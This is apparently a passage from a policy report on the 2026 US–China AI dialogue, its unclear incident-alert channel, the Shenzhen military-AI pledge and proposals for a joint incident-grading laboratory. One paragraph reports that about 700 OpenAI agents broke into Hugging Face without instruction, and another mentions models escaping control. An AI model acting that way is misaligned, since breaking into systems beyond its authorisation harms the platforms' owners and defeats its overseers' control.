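Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but didn't formalise it. On 20 September, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier in charge of economic policy, in New York. According to CCTV News (2026), China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first dialogue on AI, held within the two countries' trade talks.

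Five days later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical. The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology, where the Chinese text uses "AI". The next exchange is due by November in the American text and in November in the Chinese one. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that the two countries agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

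The announcement did not say what would count as an incident. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that nobody had explained how serious an event had to be or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that, as late as 17 November, there was no public information about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

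The two sides may have different events in mind. Bessent spoke in September of incidents that could threaten national security. Yuyuan Tantian wrote of models that escape or get out of control. It wanted the November talks to settle which events countries should report, how quickly, what information they should share, and what should happen if a country fails to report.

In July, about 700 AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models, without being told to. If the definition of a reportable incident covers loss of control, the US government should have alerted Beijing at once. But American officials could reasonably have said nothing if the test is whether an incident threatens China's national security.

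Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, asked several analysts whether the channel would work. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua thought it could become the first US–China mechanism specifically for AI crises. He said the two countries don't need to trust each other for this, only to recognize that both are vulnerable, and that named contacts and a way of classifying incidents would help each side judge the other's intentions early in a crisis. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School in Singapore agreed that the mechanism would be easy to set up but doubted that the two governments would use it well. Their record isn't good, as US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

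Harjani also missed the private sector. A company will usually be the first to know that its system has misbehaved. An alert then has to pass from an engineer to a lawyer, a chief executive and an official before anyone calls Beijing, and each of them may have a reason to wait.

Nuclear accidents are a useful comparison. The Soviet Union said nothing for two days after the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986, until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. By September, governments had adopted a convention that obliges a country to give early warning of an accident that could affect others. In 1990 nuclear experts added a seven-level scale so that officials and the public could tell a minor fault from a disaster. AI incidents leave no airborne trace for other countries to detect, so a country would depend far more on its rival's honesty.

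A joint research body could do for AI what those experts did for nuclear accidents. Its staff could take 50 past incidents, have American and Chinese specialists grade them separately, and find out where they disagree. This needs no secret models or expensive chips, and could produce a first version within months. It also has a more obvious official user than any other work a small joint team could do.

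### What the November meeting produced

On 10 November Bessent said that Trump's coming meeting with Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He also expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would have given technical researchers a clear role.

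When Xi and Trump met on 19 November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and make sure that AI always stays under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). The same day, Trump said the United States opposed global AI rules that could constrain the technology (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

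The main result came the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). Taken at face value, this goes well beyond the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

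The pledge is also much vaguer. Bessent described it once as covering any military decision and once as covering major actions, which are very different promises. China's published account of the meeting includes Xi's general call for human control but no military pledge. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge would work. The two governments have not said, for example, whether an automated air defence system would still be allowed.

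Neither government's account of Shenzhen includes an exchange of testing methods, a list of incidents or a contact for the new channel. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) wrote in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the next round of the dialogue was still due that month. He proposed that the two countries next discuss what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system, because an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong. The public record for November therefore shows a broad statement of principle but no sign of the technical work that Bessent had expected.

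The rivalry continued before and after the meeting. Three days before it, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. After the meeting, Bessent said that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He saw no conflict between this and the military agreement, and he may be right, since neither country has to slow down to keep humans in charge of missiles.

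Bessent and He, the officials who negotiate tariffs, also lead the dialogue. They have direct access to their presidents, which the scientists lack. But a dispute over soybeans could now delay a meeting about AI incidents, and neither man's ministry tests AI models. In the United States, CAISI does that testing, and it is part of the Commerce Department. Unless someone adds technical staff from both countries, a laboratory's findings would reach the dialogue only in secondhand summaries.

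The next table separates what public documents show from what they leave open.

| Channel | Documented | Not shown |
|---|---|---|
| RAINS | Limits in the 1994 protocol that follow the model's uneven pattern | How much cleaner air the protocol itself brought |
| International AI Safety Report | Its risk categories in the expert report behind California's law; its writers on an EU drafting group | That any government decided differently because of it |
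| UN panel | A large majority for its members, against American opposition | Any effect on national policy |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Joint statements by leading Chinese and Western scientists | That officials or companies adopted red lines because of them |
| US–China dialogue and channel | Matching announcements by both governments in September | Agreed incident types, or any use of the channel |

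RAINS is the only case with strong evidence that research shaped what governments agreed to, and the only one that gave negotiators numbers for each country. The AI assessments describe dangers well, but diplomats can't use those descriptions as treaty limits.

### Openings in 2026 and 2027

Reuters reported in December that the White House has promised minimum standards for AI companies' internal controls by 31 January 2027. Six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. No new research could be ready by either date, but existing work could, such as the testing software that several national institutes already share. Once the auditors start work, they will discover what they can't check, so a joint team may do better to aim for the first revision of the standards than the first version.

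China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for AI systems at every stage from development to use. Chinese national laws usually take years, but standards can come much sooner, and the scientists who helped write the Singapore Consensus are well placed to suggest some. If Beijing and Washington adopted the same incident scale, each could call it a national standard without having to acknowledge copying the other.

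American states may move faster than the federal government. SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend, by January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definition of a frontier model. The department must consider the thresholds in international standards when making its recommendations. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could try cooperating with China first and build trust while the federal government moved more slowly. Although states can't run foreign policy, they can adopt a good test that a Chinese laboratory helped develop.

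The EU plans to review its code of practice at least every two years, so a review is due by the summer of 2027. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami. That is too soon for research, but it leaves enough time to name points of contact.

### How influence brings rivalry back

Influence makes insulation harder, because the more a result matters to governments, the more they will want to control it, starting with the data. A country could have got a smaller emissions cut by exaggerating the cost of filters in its figures for RAINS. IIASA limited this by calculating every country's costs with the same method and letting the other countries see the assumptions. A laboratory that graded AI incidents would face the same problem, since each government would like its own companies' accidents to look minor. Specialists could grade incidents without knowing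 the country involved, although a famous case would be hard to disguise.

Governments may also try to edit the conclusions. The IPCC lets them approve the summary of each climate report line by line. In 2014 they removed figures grouping countries' emissions by income from one summary, because some feared that rivals would use the figures against them in the next negotiations. The scientists kept the figures in the full report. A government can't easily reject a text it has approved, so line-by-line approval is useful. But if American and Chinese officials both had a veto, they might leave very little in the summary about either country's models. The International AI Safety Report lets governments comment but leaves the final decision to the writers. That rule suits a body with rival members better, even if it makes it easier for Washington to withhold its support.

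The laboratory should give every member its results on the same day. If it briefed one government a week before its rival, it would be taking a side, whatever the briefing contained. It should also publish members' questions along with its answers, which would discourage governments from asking questions only to embarrass a rival.

Staff who move into government are harder to regulate. The laboratory could make them wait six months before negotiating over anything they had worked on, but a longer ban would make them much less useful. Their former colleagues also have to assume that anything they shared with them has reached a ministry, which is a small problem if the laboratory has few secrets.

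The most useful rule may be the RAINS team's practice of telling negotiators what each target would cost and leaving the choice to them. A joint AI laboratory could likewise report that a meter misses one training run in 20 and estimate the added cost of missing only one in 100. The governments bound by the treaty would then decide whether one in 20 is good enough.
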